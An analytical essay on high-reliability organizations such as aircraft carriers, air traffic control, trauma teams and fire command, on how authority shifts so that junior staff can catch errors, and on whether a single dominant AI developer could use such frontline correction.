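# High-Reliability Organizations: Frontline Error Detection under Central Command, and Whether a Single AI Leader Could Use It

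## The problem of command and correction

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous technology, must keep serious failures near zero, and almost always does. The best-known example is a United States Navy aircraft carrier during flight operations. The ship has a steep hierarchy of rank, and its officers can enforce orders in ways no civilian employer can. Yet the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck may halt all launches and landings without asking a superior, and in the right circumstances must. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported this rule in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) after spending considerable time aboard several carriers. A sailor who halts operations wrongly may face criticism afterwards but no penalty, and one who was right often receives public congratulations.

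The rule is odd because command and correction usually interfere with each other. Central command lets an organization act quickly toward a single aim, because one person decides and the rest act. But the people who see a fault first tend to be junior, and a chain of command discourages them from speaking up and slows their reports when they do. Dispersed authority lets more people act on what they see, at the risk that parts of the organization work against one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow describes such a case in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. After dioxins contaminated an 18-story government building in Binghamton, New York, the public agencies and private firms with a stake in it fought over the cause, the definition of the risk, who was responsible and who controlled the cleanup.

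Coherence is an organization's ability to pursue one aim without its parts working against each other. Self-correction is its ability to find and fix its own errors before they do serious harm. The Binghamton agencies had little coherence. An aircraft carrier appears to have plenty of both, and it is not obvious how.

### Terms

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity roughly as the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in unplanned ways, so that operators cannot see what is happening or cannot make sense of it in time. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, because trouble in one stage can appear elsewhere.

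Tight coupling means that a failure spreads from one part to the next too fast for people to step in. When one component of a dam gives way, nobody can isolate the failure before other components follow. In a loosely coupled system such as a university, another teacher can take a sick colleague's class, and a dean can usually retract a bad decision. Perrow's examples show that coupling and interactive complexity vary separately.

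| | Few unexpected interactions | Many unexpected interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |

Redundancy means that more than one person or device can do a task or notice a fault. On a carrier, crews reset the four arresting engines, the machinery behind the arresting cables, for the weight and speed of each incoming aircraft, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as they work. Redundancy fails when all the checkers share a blind spot and miss the same fault. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines, so, as Rochlin and colleagues note, all four can be wrong together only if the error comes from the tower. The tower therefore has further checks of its own.

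An authority shift is the temporary transfer of a decision from the person with rank to the person with the relevant knowledge. For example, an officer might let a veteran petty officer decide how to clear a jammed cable, then resume command. Stop authority is the right, and often the duty, of a junior person to halt an operation without asking a superior, as on the flight deck. Calling a halt requires less knowledge than taking over a decision, because the sailor needs to know only that something looks wrong, not what to do next.

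Researchers dispute the HRO label. Roberts once proposed counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically and did not, and treating a count in the tens of thousands as high reliability. Dulac and colleagues rightly object that almost any hazardous business still in operation would pass this test. They add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities. Bourrier (2011) records in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* that Rochlin would have preferred "reliability-seeking", because "high reliability" suggests a fixed standard already reached. Rochlin's list of criteria, which Roberts reproduces in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, concerns the demands on an organization more than its record. For example, such an organization cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output, and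 it avoids learning its main task by trial and error, because its first error might leave it no chance to try again. These criteria are more usable than the count, though they leave open how well any given organization meets the demands.

### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow made the case against such organizations in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He called an accident normal when it results from a system's own complexity and tight coupling, regardless of who runs the system. Such accidents may be rare, but better training and more effort will not eliminate them.

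His starting point was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed. Three had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone, but the failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted.

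The same analysis leads to the problem of command. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events run fast and in a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the whole. A complex system needs decentralized control, because trouble begins when small failures combine in unexpected ways, and only the operators near the equipment can work out what is going on. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs both kinds of control at once, which Perrow thought "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to arrange. He saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would greatly reduce efficiency. He also observed that risky systems were mostly too centralized, because designers and managers like to keep power at the center. Where the possible catastrophe was large enough, he advised abandoning the technology, scaling it back sharply, or rebuilding it in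 a simpler, more loosely coupled form.

Perrow's sorting of industries is the weak part of his theory and a poor guide to which industries will fail. He conceded in a footnote that he might have judged a system's coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add that commercial aircraft, which he put among the most dangerous systems, have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining and many kinds of manufacturing, which he rated as simpler or more loosely coupled, have a high one.

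The dilemma about who should decide remains despite this criticism, because it arises as long as some systems are both fast and baffling. But it assumes that an organization has one structure for all occasions. An organization that can shift authority would avoid at least part of the dilemma, and most replies to Perrow start from this possibility.

### The Berkeley project

Research on HROs began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, shortly after Perrow's book. It was started by Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps, Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts, who studied organizational behavior at the business school. Karl Weick, a theorist of organizations then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. La Porte and Perrow knew the same evidence because, according to Bourrier, both had served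 on the special commission that President Carter convened after Three Mile Island.

Perrow was not alone in his pessimism. The general literature on organizations also implied that those working under such conditions would eventually fail, yet a few seemed to be doing far better than that. This puzzled the group, which deliberately chose some of these exceptions to study: the federal air traffic control system, the grid operations of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two aircraft carriers, the USS *Enterprise* and the USS *Carl Vinson*. The group later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the *Carl Vinson*. People from the other organizations also attended, and the managers found that they all faced much the same problems.

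The carriers were the hardest case to explain. Air traffic control and the power utility rely on long training and stable teams, but a carrier has a young, largely inexperienced crew, and half of its officers leave every year. The researchers had also expected a warship to run strictly on formal orders and salutes, but the flight deck did not.

Roberts acknowledges that most researchers in the field still choose organizations for their success, which is the outcome they want to explain. Without comparable organizations that did the same things and failed, nobody can tell which habits produced the safety and which merely accompanied it.

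A sharper objection is that the chosen cases were never the kind Perrow had in mind. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handoffs and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to repair a mistake before it matters. Rochlin and colleagues are closer to this view than they sound, since they also say that civil controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge", though they place carriers much nearer to it. Dulac and colleagues reply that a carrier in peacetime, which is when Rochlin's team was aboard, can usually delay or divert its aircraft, and that this slack accounts for much of its safety. If so, carriers show that rank and frontline correction can coexist, but not that they can do so in a system with no time to spare.

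### Why the question arises for AI

A single AI leader is one company, state project or coalition so far ahead in AI that its choices largely settle how the technology develops. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) defines a more extreme case, the "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. An AI leader may still have rivals, courts and a government above it, but a large enough lead could turn it into a singleton. *AI centralization and the One Ring* describes the worry that one project will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, and use it to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else.

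Some writers expect such an outcome, and some want a version of it. Matolcsi's *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026) argues that a single dominant military power or coalition will probably emerge within our lifetime, since the alternative is an endless cold war among increasingly well-armed rivals. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) grants that merging the Western projects would probably reduce racing between them, but leans against the merger because it might concentrate power.

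Much of this discussion treats the leader as a single mind. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) holds that a world with one dominant AI makes the problem "very simple" in a sense, because everything then depends on aligning that one system, or making its goals fit human interests. Describing a machine as a single mind may be fair, but the argument easily slips into describing the thousands of people who would build and run it the same way, which is inaccurate. Formal work makes a similar simplification. The race model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats each firm as one player who chooses an intensity of effort. Such a model can describe how firms react to one another, but it cannot describe a firm whose engineers know about a fault that its directors have not heard of.

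AI developers are organizations with internal divisions. Brookings' *Researchers united* recalls that after a board dismissed its chief executive, AI staff threatened to leave together and got the chief executive back. Merging developers would not remove these divisions, since Forethought expects that teams inside a single project might still race each other. Bostrom allowed for this from the start, writing that a singleton "need not be monolithic".

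An organization can also be coherent, free of open quarrels, and wrong. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and conclude that an organization can comply fully with every safety process and still produce a catastrophe. The three disasters show that this can happen, though not how often, so a leader's unity and orderly paperwork are weak evidence that it is on the right course.

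Proposals for a central project have begun to address this problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would give a board of technical experts legal power to block the training of new models, and would separate the team that estimates risks from the people who manage them. These checks operate near the top, and HRO research adds a role for frontline workers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies that research to AI, notes that such organizations spread safety duties widely while keeping it clear who is accountable for each decision. A leader that did the same might act in a unified way and still hear about its mistakes. But Forethought points out that checks inside a lone project are a matter of policy, and a project with no competitors can drop them more easily than a company can escape its market.

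### Three kinds of error

Whether frontline correction would help a single AI leader depends on what has gone wrong.

A fault in operation is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. For example, if a crew sets the arresting gear for a heavier aircraft than the one landing, the cable can tear the hook off the plane, and the plane is lost. Experienced personnel told Rochlin and colleagues that perhaps six or seven serious errors of this sort had occurred across the fleet in twenty years. The equivalent at an AI company would be a training run that continues after its monitoring has failed. Stop authority works well for such faults because somebody close to the work can see them.

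A bad plan is dangerous even when everyone carries it out correctly. The Navy once cut two weeks from a carrier's training period to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. The crew coped, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. No sailor on deck could have fixed that by halting a landing, because the length of the training period is a policy decision about how the system is set up, while halting a landing is an operating decision made while running it. The Navy lets any sailor stop a launch, but the researchers describe it as a "can-do" organization, visibly reluctant to admit that it is not ready until things have gone very far. An AI developer whose schedule leaves too little time for testing also has a bad plan, however carefully its staff run the tests.

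A harmful goal at the top is worse, because a crew that catches every slip only achieves it more dependably. Outsiders normally provide the remedy. Bostrom lists what happens to a state that goes wrong: rivals overtake it, neighbors intervene, its people leave, and reformers can copy better-run societies. None of these checks operates on a singleton, and they would weaken as an AI leader got further ahead. *AI centralization and the One Ring* describes the same loss from the leader's side, as power that shields its holder from the social pressures that keep most people decent, and predicts this for organizations as much as for individuals.

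The founding studies of HROs cover some of these errors much better than others. Roberts points out that the team studied parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations on a ship that belongs to a task force, a navy and a defense department, and she concedes that this narrow focus may have led them to solve the wrong problem. The team could watch sailors catch a wrong cable setting, but the study did not cover the decision about where to send the ship and why.

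## What observers saw on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control

The Berkeley researchers learned how carriers work mostly by going to sea on them. Over three years, three senior members of the group followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise* under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Bourrier reports that they went aboard for five to ten days at a time and typed up their notes every few hours when the ship's work allowed. They also split up, so one might work the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. The group did similar fieldwork in control centers of the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control in the United States.

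The project began with interviews and surveys, which were of little use. Roberts points out that writing a questionnaire requires knowing roughly what goes on, and no literature existed from which an outsider could have learned it. The Navy's manuals described single tasks in great detail but rarely explained how the tasks fit together, and a senior chief told the team that the written guidance "rarely helps when you really need it". One researcher found out how much the manuals left out by trying to park aircraft on the model that the crew uses to plan the deck. The researcher jammed the model deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push a plane over the side.

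Most of the findings appear in two papers. Rochlin and colleagues describe the carriers. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) also covers air traffic control and gives the clearest account of how authority moves.

### Three patterns of authority

La Porte and Consolini found that the same people ran the same organization in three different ways, depending on how much was going on.

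In the routine mode, the organization looks like an ordinary bureaucracy. Higher-ranking people make decisions according to written procedures, and juniors do what their superiors tell them. Superiors ask juniors for little comment.

A rising workload is the signal to switch to the high-tempo mode, for example when a carrier must launch and recover many aircraft in a short time. Decisions then go to whoever has the skill, even if that person is junior. Chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted specialists, advise commanders and guide young lieutenants. People argue, and superiors want to hear how the work is going from those they would ordinarily just instruct. When the workload drops, decisions follow rank again.

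The emergency mode begins with an unmistakable sign of a particular danger, such as a fire on the flight deck. Everyone takes a prearranged role and follows a script the crew has rehearsed, so there is little to discuss.

| Mode | What brings it on | Who decides | Feedback from juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Ordinary load | The person with rank, following written procedure | Superiors seldom seek it |
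| **High-tempo** | Rising load | The person with the relevant skill | Superiors seek it, and people argue |
| **Emergency** | A clear sign of a known danger | Each person, within a rehearsed role | Mostly in drills, before the event |

Later accounts often merge the last two modes, high-tempo work and emergencies. Roberts's summary of the early findings covers both with a single practice, deference to expertise. In the 1991 paper they are nearly opposites, because a crew improvises during high-tempo work but follows a script in an emergency such as a deck fire.

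The distinction weakens one of Leveson and colleagues' complaints, that HRO theorists expect frontline workers to know what to do in a crisis when often they do not. Operators have prevented some accidents by ignoring a procedure and caused others the same way, and usually people can tell which cases are which only in hindsight. Leveson and colleagues would have experts work out safe responses in advance, for the system as a whole, and then train operators to carry them out. La Porte and Consolini saw carriers doing something close to this. The two camps still disagree about emergencies for which nobody has planned a response. Leveson and colleagues want operators to have information about the whole system before they improvise in these cases, and a sailor on a noisy deck may not have it.

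Switching between modes takes practice, and carrier crews get a great deal of it. A senior staff officer described the different arrangements to Rochlin and colleagues as "overlays" on the formal organization, which the crew adopts as the task requires. Many officers change roles repeatedly in one active day. They can do so partly because they know each other's work. In an emergency, most officers and a fair share of the senior enlisted men could do several jobs besides their own. Karl Weick later gave a theoretical account in which shared assumptions take the place of many orders.

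The Navy's rapid turnover may also help. Almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. A new officer has a few weeks to learn the job, much of it from enlisted specialists he formally commands, so he is already used to deferring to a chief's knowledge when a busy day comes. Rochlin and colleagues also credit turnover with keeping people alert, because newcomers question old procedures and the chiefs have to defend them. They acknowledge drawbacks too, including improvements that disappear when the people who made them move on. Their case for turnover is plausible, but air traffic control also does well with fairly low turnover, so high turnover cannot be a general requirement.

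### Setting the arresting gear

A carrier landing shows how the checking works. The plane's tailhook has to catch one of four arresting cables. If the cables are set too heavy, they can tear off the hook, and if they are set too light, the plane can roll off the end of the angled deck into the sea.

As a plane approaches, the crew identifies it to determine its speed and weight, and the four separate teams set their engines by hand. Crew members repeat the settings in the tower and on the platform beside the deck, where a landing signal officer guides the pilot in. All this passes over a communications net, and many of the people listening have other jobs to do. The talk sounds like chatter to a visitor. According to Rochlin and colleagues, experienced listeners mostly wait for something that does not fit rather than follow every word, and they react almost at once when they hear it.

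On a day of heavy flying, the teams make between six hundred and a thousand settings. The researchers were aboard the *Enterprise* in April 1987 for its 250,000th arrested landing, by which time its teams had made about a million settings. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. On the much newer *Carl Vinson*, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first seventy thousand landings.

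The figure of a million settings slightly overstates the record. A plane catches only one of the four cables, so each landing tests one setting, and the 250,000 landings are a better measure. Statistically, that many landings without a loss are compatible with a true rate as high as one in about 80,000. Rochlin and colleagues made a tighter estimate from the few serious errors that experienced personnel remembered across the fleet. They put the rate at about one per million settings, which they compare to the chance of a midair collision on a domestic airline flight. The rate per landing is four times higher, but still very low for a task that young sailors perform by hand hundreds of times a day.

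It is harder to say how much the listeners contributed to this. The Navy does not count a wrong setting as a reportable incident if somebody corrects it in time, so there is no record of how many errors the crew caught. If they caught hundreds, the listening saved many aircraft, but if the setters almost never made mistakes, most of it was unnecessary. The researchers describe people reacting instantly to anything odd, which suggests that the listeners did catch errors, but a count from even one deployment would have been more informative than the figure of a million.

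The crew uses the same method for less mechanical decisions. Relatively junior officers nominally make crucial choices in the Combat Direction Center, the room from which the ship fights. Senior officers oversee them even in calm periods, and others are "just watching" each other's work from the same room or elsewhere. No other room could replace the center, but every task done there has a backup somewhere. For instance, if the ship can no longer direct its fighters, a radar plane or another vessel in the group can. People in most workplaces would resent such constant scrutiny, but Rochlin and colleagues found that Navy personnel regarded it as cooperation.

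### A busy radar sector

When traffic is light, one or two air traffic controllers handle a sector of airspace. If there are two, one typically watches the radar and talks to pilots while the other keeps track of flight plans and coordinates with neighboring sectors. La Porte and Consolini report that as traffic builds up, a third controller, and sometimes a fourth, comes over to the screen unasked. These extra controllers watch the same traffic and, without giving orders, point out possible conflicts, usually by asking a question or making a suggestion.

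In the radar room, it is probably safer for a helper to ask the controller questions than to give pilots orders. If a helper told one pilot to climb while the responsible controller was telling another to do the same, the two instructions could cause the collision the helper was trying to prevent. A question about an aircraft draws the controller's attention to it and leaves one person in charge of the sector. The controller still makes the decision, but more people look for what he or she might miss. Authority therefore doesn't quite shift as it can on a carrier at high tempo, where a chief may in effect make the decision.

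The habit works only if the helpers arrive early. Fixed rules keep aircraft five miles apart, but two jets flying toward each other at cruising speed cover that distance in about twenty seconds. Most of the safety margin therefore comes from noticing a conflict well before that, which is easier with more people watching. The helpers also have to be free, so a manager who saved money by keeping every controller busy with a full sector would end the practice without changing any rules.

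*High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a more recent study of air traffic control, finds that the principles of HRO theory apply thoroughly only in operations, even though people throughout the organizations know things that matter for safety. The managers who decide how many controllers to employ work outside operations, where the principles apply less well.

### What rank is for

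Rochlin and colleagues conclude that rank helps keep carriers safe, calling it the "lubricant" that makes the informal processes work.

Their best example is planning the next day's flights. Officers from many units argue, in person and over the phone, about how to trade off the mission against training, maintenance, weapons loading and the handling of aircraft on deck. Each resists demands that would endanger his own unit or wear it out, and presses his own demands on the others. A superior gives a direct order only when they reach an impasse, which is rare.

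Such arguments stay manageable because nobody's position depends on winning them. Relative rank on a ship is largely stable, and promotion follows known rules. An officer can give way to a chief on a technical point without losing rank, and a junior can object to a plan without threatening anyone's job. Officers of the same rank do compete for good ratings, but each gains when the unit performs well. The researchers rarely saw people hoard information or undermine one another, behavior they thought common in civilian organizations, particularly public ones. People can also discuss a disagreement for longer because everyone knows who will decide if they can't settle it.

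Informants in the carrier research thought that politics played little part in promotion below the rank of captain and a larger part above it. The research therefore covers the levels where rank is most likely to support frank argument. An admiral's staff, or the officials in Washington who set the carriers' schedules, might have looked quite different.

Rank also allowed the Navy to treat errors and offenses differently. One carrier captain urged the crew to report their mistakes, and had just jailed a catapult operator for absence without leave. The two policies are compatible, because a sailor who reports a mistake gives the crew information it needs, while one who goes missing leaves it without someone it relies on. Punishing absence may even make leniency toward mistakes more believable, because sailors can see which conduct is punished. But confessing to a captain who can lock people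 up is frightening, and a speech would hardly be enough to change that. The crew could also see that nobody was penalized for mistakenly halting work on the flight deck, which was more persuasive.

### Problems with the evidence

The researchers were open about having chosen successes. According to Bourrier, they decided in advance which organizations were highly reliable and did not intend to test a larger sample. *What do we really know about HROs*, a short review written for companies, notes that the organizations had run nearly free of error "in the researchers' view in any case". The choice of cases matters more for the claim that the crews' practices kept them safe than for the description of those practices.

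Roberts illustrates the danger with a story she calls apocryphal. On the eve of the Second World War, an officer inspecting an American artillery crew noticed that one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched when the gun fired. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war recognized the old drill for holding the horses. An observer trying to explain the crew's good shooting might well have listed the outstretched arm among its causes. Roberts suspects that the organizations her team studied also had obsolete practices, which the team could not recognize because it knew little of their history.

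Another difficulty is that good habits and good engineering arrived together, so three years of watching crews in the 1980s could not separate their effects. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives the number of United States naval aircraft destroyed as 776 in 1954 and seven in 2015. These numbers are not a rate, because the size of the fleet and the hours it flew also changed, but the improvement is clearly enormous. Over the same decades, the Navy adopted the angled flight deck, which lets a plane that misses the cables fly off again, along with better landing aids and radar control of the approach.

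A matched comparison might have done so, but the project had none. Rochlin and colleagues admit that their work was far from complete in this respect. They thought American carrier operations were so unlike those of other navies that they could be measured only against American expectations. They did suggest one natural test, a large carrier that the Soviet Union was fitting out. The Soviet navy was more rigid and formal than the American one and gave its enlisted men far less training on the job. Rochlin and colleagues expected it to need several long rounds of training, probably with some loss of life, and doubted that it would match American operations before the end of the century. Even if they were right, the Soviet navy's inexperience with large carriers could also have explained the result.

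The *Enterprise* itself allowed a closer comparison, between its flight deck and its bridge, from which officers navigate the ship. The bridge ran on more formal and traditional rules, and Roberts thought that something like the deck's rules would help there too. The ship had taken a quarter of a million landings without losing a plane to a wrong cable setting, but during these years it ran onto Bishop Rock, a charted rock off San Diego, while being steered from the bridge.

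This is suggestive, but it is one accident. Rochlin and colleagues think a difficult exercise, which combined elements of what were usually two, was at least part of the cause. That would make it a scheduling problem, which less formality on the bridge might not have solved. Blaming the bridge's formality would require evidence that somebody junior saw the danger and kept quiet, and they report none. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding as a sign that combat stress degrades reliability. That reading has less support, since the ship was on an exercise near its home coast. The accident does show that a ship with a good record at one activity can do much worse at another.

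The researchers depended on the Navy for access, thanked it in print as a "gracious host", and published in the *Naval War College Review*. Their article concludes that a carrier needs experienced chiefs and enough time at sea, and that this implies a minimum budget. That conclusion gave the Navy a useful argument when money was tight, though Rochlin later wrote that making things work better had not been the purpose of the project. Perrow accused the researchers of having "gone native", meaning they had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them.

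The charge is a fair warning, but it does not refute the findings, since the article also reports the Navy's failings over training and readiness. Bourrier defends closeness as a condition of ethnography, the study of people through long observation of their daily lives. Perrow relied mainly on documents written after something had gone wrong, and so did Scott Sagan, who later drew a darker picture from the history of nuclear weapons accidents. Such documents overrepresent failure, while a visitor's notes probably overrepresent good days. A more practical complaint comes from Bourrier, who is sympathetic but finds few details of how the group did its fieldwork, which makes the work hard for others to repeat.

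### What counts as highly reliable

Roberts cites *The Problem of Defining High Reliability Organisations*, by the sociologist Hopkins, as an example of a frequent criticism, that the field's many authors do not agree on what an HRO is. She concedes that the contributors to her own book do not agree either, but replies that Rochlin's criteria, which concern the demands on an organization, already drew fairly clear boundaries.

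HROs can be defined by the demands they face or by their safety record, and both definitions have problems. If the demands define the category, an organization can belong to it and still have a terrible accident, so membership is no evidence of safety. If the record defines it, every serious accident raises the question of whether the organization was ever an HRO, which makes the theory hard to test. Bourrier notes that the founders never considered NASA an HRO. This is defensible, given how many known problems the agency accepted in order to keep flying. Dulac and colleagues count more than 3,000 waivers among just over 4,000 of the shuttle's most critical components. But if the theory leaves out the best-known failures, its proponents need to explain why an organization doesn't qualify before it has an accident. Carriers and air traffic control also had serious accidents in 2024 and 2025,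 and the founders could not exclude those organizations so easily.

Hopkins also criticized Perrow's normal accident theory. Bourrier reports that he denied that Three Mile Island was a normal accident and doubted that any accident could be one. In *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins lists the theory among the field's widely cited but problematic ones. Doubts about the HRO label are therefore no reason to adopt Perrow's theory instead.

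### Whether the systems are tightly coupled

Leveson and colleagues doubt that carriers and air traffic control are tightly coupled, and also that they are complex in Perrow's sense. On complexity, they quote La Porte and Consolini's own 1991 paper, which describes people who "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and use technology that has become stable and well understood. If that is right, carrier crews do not face the baffling interactions that worried Perrow.

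Rochlin and colleagues, by contrast, write that nobody, on or off the ship, can know the content and order of every task that safe flying requires. The *Carl Vinson* once tried to install a computer system that needed almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, which proved nearly impossible to provide. Leveson and colleagues are right about the equipment, since engineers understand catapults and cables very well. But they underrate the difficulty of coordinating the thousands of people who work around it. The crew knows how to do this only collectively, and has to relearn it as members leave.

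Both sides also draw opposite lessons from the same history of technical change. Leveson and colleagues see only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of carriers, while Rochlin and colleagues stress that jets and the angled deck forced crews to relearn their work at sea, without books to guide them. Either way, crews had years to absorb each change. They would not have that time with a technology that changed every few months, and the carrier studies don't show how well their habits would work under those conditions.

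Safety conflicts with other goals on a peacetime carrier more than the critics claim. Leveson and colleagues argue that a carrier's main aim in peacetime is to launch and land aircraft safely, so safety hardly conflicts with anything, and a captain can cancel flights in bad weather without giving up much. But Rochlin and colleagues describe a ship that carries as many aircraft and spares as it can, although carrying fewer would make moving them much less dangerous. The Navy accepts the added danger because it wants a ship that can fight. Leveson and colleagues also allow that training may compete with safety. Their point about war is stronger. Speed may then matter more than the safety of aircraft or even of the ship, and the researchers did not observe a carrier at war.

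A deeper objection is that a system can be unsafe even if every part is reliable in the engineer's sense of doing what its specification requires. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs produced a brief spurious signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers had expected. As specified, the software took this signal to mean that the craft had landed and shut off the engines too early, so it crashed even though every part had worked. The carrier's checks have the same limit. A dozen listeners can notice that a team has set an engine for the wrong weight, but if the official table of weights were wrong, they would all hear the number they expected and stay silent.

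The most useful objection is about the authority to stop an operation. Leveson and colleagues argue that a junior sailor can safely have the power to abort a landing because using it can only move the system into a safe state. The plane flies on over open sea, where there is usually little other traffic, and tries again, so the sailor does not need to understand the whole operation to make that choice.

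The same choice is less simple at a crowded airport, where a pilot who breaks off a landing may climb into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway. Near misses of this kind have happened. Pilots still need the right to break off, but they and the controller may not see the new danger in time, and only people who can change the procedures or the runways can remove it. The sailor's freedom to say stop thus depends on designers and planners having already made it safe to stop.

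In a 1994 reply to critics, which Bourrier cites, La Porte said his group had never set out to refute Perrow and presented its research as a continuation of Perrow's. Read that way, the carrier studies show that a steep hierarchy can let its most junior members interrupt it every day, at high speed, without falling into disorder. That finding is useful, though narrower than the studies' admirers often claim. The studies don't show what happens when no safe state is close at hand. A reactor, for example, keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, and someone still has to cool it.

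## How authority moves in nuclear plants, fire command and trauma teams

On an aircraft carrier, the most skilled people make the decisions when work is heavy, and the most senior people make them when it is light. The researchers who went aboard were less clear about who decides when to hand authority to the more skilled person, and how the senior person takes it back. Studies of hospital trauma teams, fire departments and nuclear plants are clearer on both points, though their findings differ a good deal.

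### Trauma teams

*Dynamic Delegation* (Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, 2006) describes the resuscitation unit of a large trauma center, where doctors stabilize people hurt in car crashes, shootings and falls. The paper uses a pseudonym for the center, but the business-school magazine Knowledge at Wharton identifies it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore and reports that Klein studied its teams for ten months. The researchers interviewed 33 people and spent about 250 hours watching teams treat about 175 patients, usually from ten feet away.

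A new trauma team forms around each patient and lasts between fifteen minutes and an hour. Three of its doctors can lead it. The attending surgeon has the most experience, the fellow is a qualified doctor spending an extra year at the center, and the admitting resident is still in training and may have arrived only days before. Only one of them leads at a time, deciding what the team treats first and what it does next, while the others may stand a few feet away and say nothing.

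The more senior doctor decides when to take the lead and when to give it back. In one case an attending walked in a few minutes after a crash victim had arrived, sat down about eight feet from the bed with a soda and a chart, and left the fellow in charge. When the patient moaned in pain, the attending went to stand beside the fellow, asked some questions, ordered particular tests and returned to the chair. The attending had taken the lead and given it back within minutes. Residents told the researchers that they step aside without being told when a senior doctor stands at their shoulder.

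Seniors take over when a patient is close to death or has an injury that the juniors have not seen before. They hold back when the case is routine, they trust the junior, and they are confident that they could repair a mistake the junior made. Temperament also matters. Staff described some attendings as micromanagers and others as laid back, so who leads the treatment of the same patient might depend on the shift.

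In an emergency, authority moves up the hierarchy, whereas on a busy carrier it often moves down. In both places, the person who knows most decides. A trauma center's attending has the highest rank and has treated the most patients, while a young lieutenant on a carrier outranks chiefs who know far more about the work. A trauma unit would run badly if it copied the carriers by pushing every urgent decision downward.

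Juniors cannot take the lead from a senior, but nurses can interrupt. Nurses rank below residents and often know more than they do. One attending said that nurses who see a resident making a mistake will either tell the resident to stop or fetch the attending. Attendings back the nurses by signing for what they have done and taking responsibility for it. New residents complain every month that the nurses have too much power, and the senior doctors ignore the complaints. The nurses' authority to stop a resident therefore depends on someone who outranks the resident and has made clear in advance that he or she will back the nurses.

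The study is better evidence about how the lead moves than about whether the system saves lives. Klein and colleagues report few conflicts and errors, but the two observers were management researchers, who would have missed many medical mistakes from ten feet away. In the second round of interviews, Klein and colleagues showed interviewees their draft conclusions and asked whether they were right. About 40 percent called them entirely accurate, and the rest suggested refinements. This is a common way to check research, but it encourages agreement. Klein and colleagues also doubt that the system helps a team learn as a group or be creative, which would matter in an organization whose work is mostly new.

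### Fire command

Unlike trauma doctors, who share a building and a profession, firefighters at a large fire may come from a dozen agencies that have never worked together. According to Government Executive's *How to Marshal the Experts in a Crisis* (2014), California firefighters developed the incident command system in the late 1970s, after a summer of fires too severe for any single company. Its most basic element is a single chain of command, which the first people to arrive set up quickly. The response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 had four separate command structures, and failures of communication and coordination among them probably added to the deaths and damage, according to *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (2023).

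The system works by filling and emptying standard positions that everyone has learned, so nobody has to invent an organization during a fire. Under the San Diego Fire-Rescue Department's *Command Procedures* (2025), the first fire officer or ranking lifeguard on the scene takes command. The commander sets the objectives and strategy, assigns people and equipment, and keeps track of them. At a small fire, the commander does nearly everything. As a fire grows, the commander appoints others to run operations, planning or supply, and keeps the jobs not yet assigned. As it shrinks, the positions close and their duties return to the commander.

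Command can also change hands. Fire Engineering's *Transfer of Command* advises officers to consider a transfer when an agency with legal authority over the site arrives, when the incident becomes more complex, or when a change would make the response more effective. It gives no fixed rule about timing and notes that a formal transfer may be more trouble than it is worth in the first minutes of a house fire.

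Bigley and Roberts's 2001 study of one fire department is the main academic study of the system. Klein and colleagues summarize three practices from it that keep the structure flexible. Commanders move people among established roles as the emergency changes. They give experienced subordinates some freedom to improvise within their tasks. And, as on the carriers, they let someone of lower rank take authority when that person has better knowledge. For example, a firefighter who has worked with the chemicals in a burning warehouse might in effect decide how crews approach it, while the commander remains in command.

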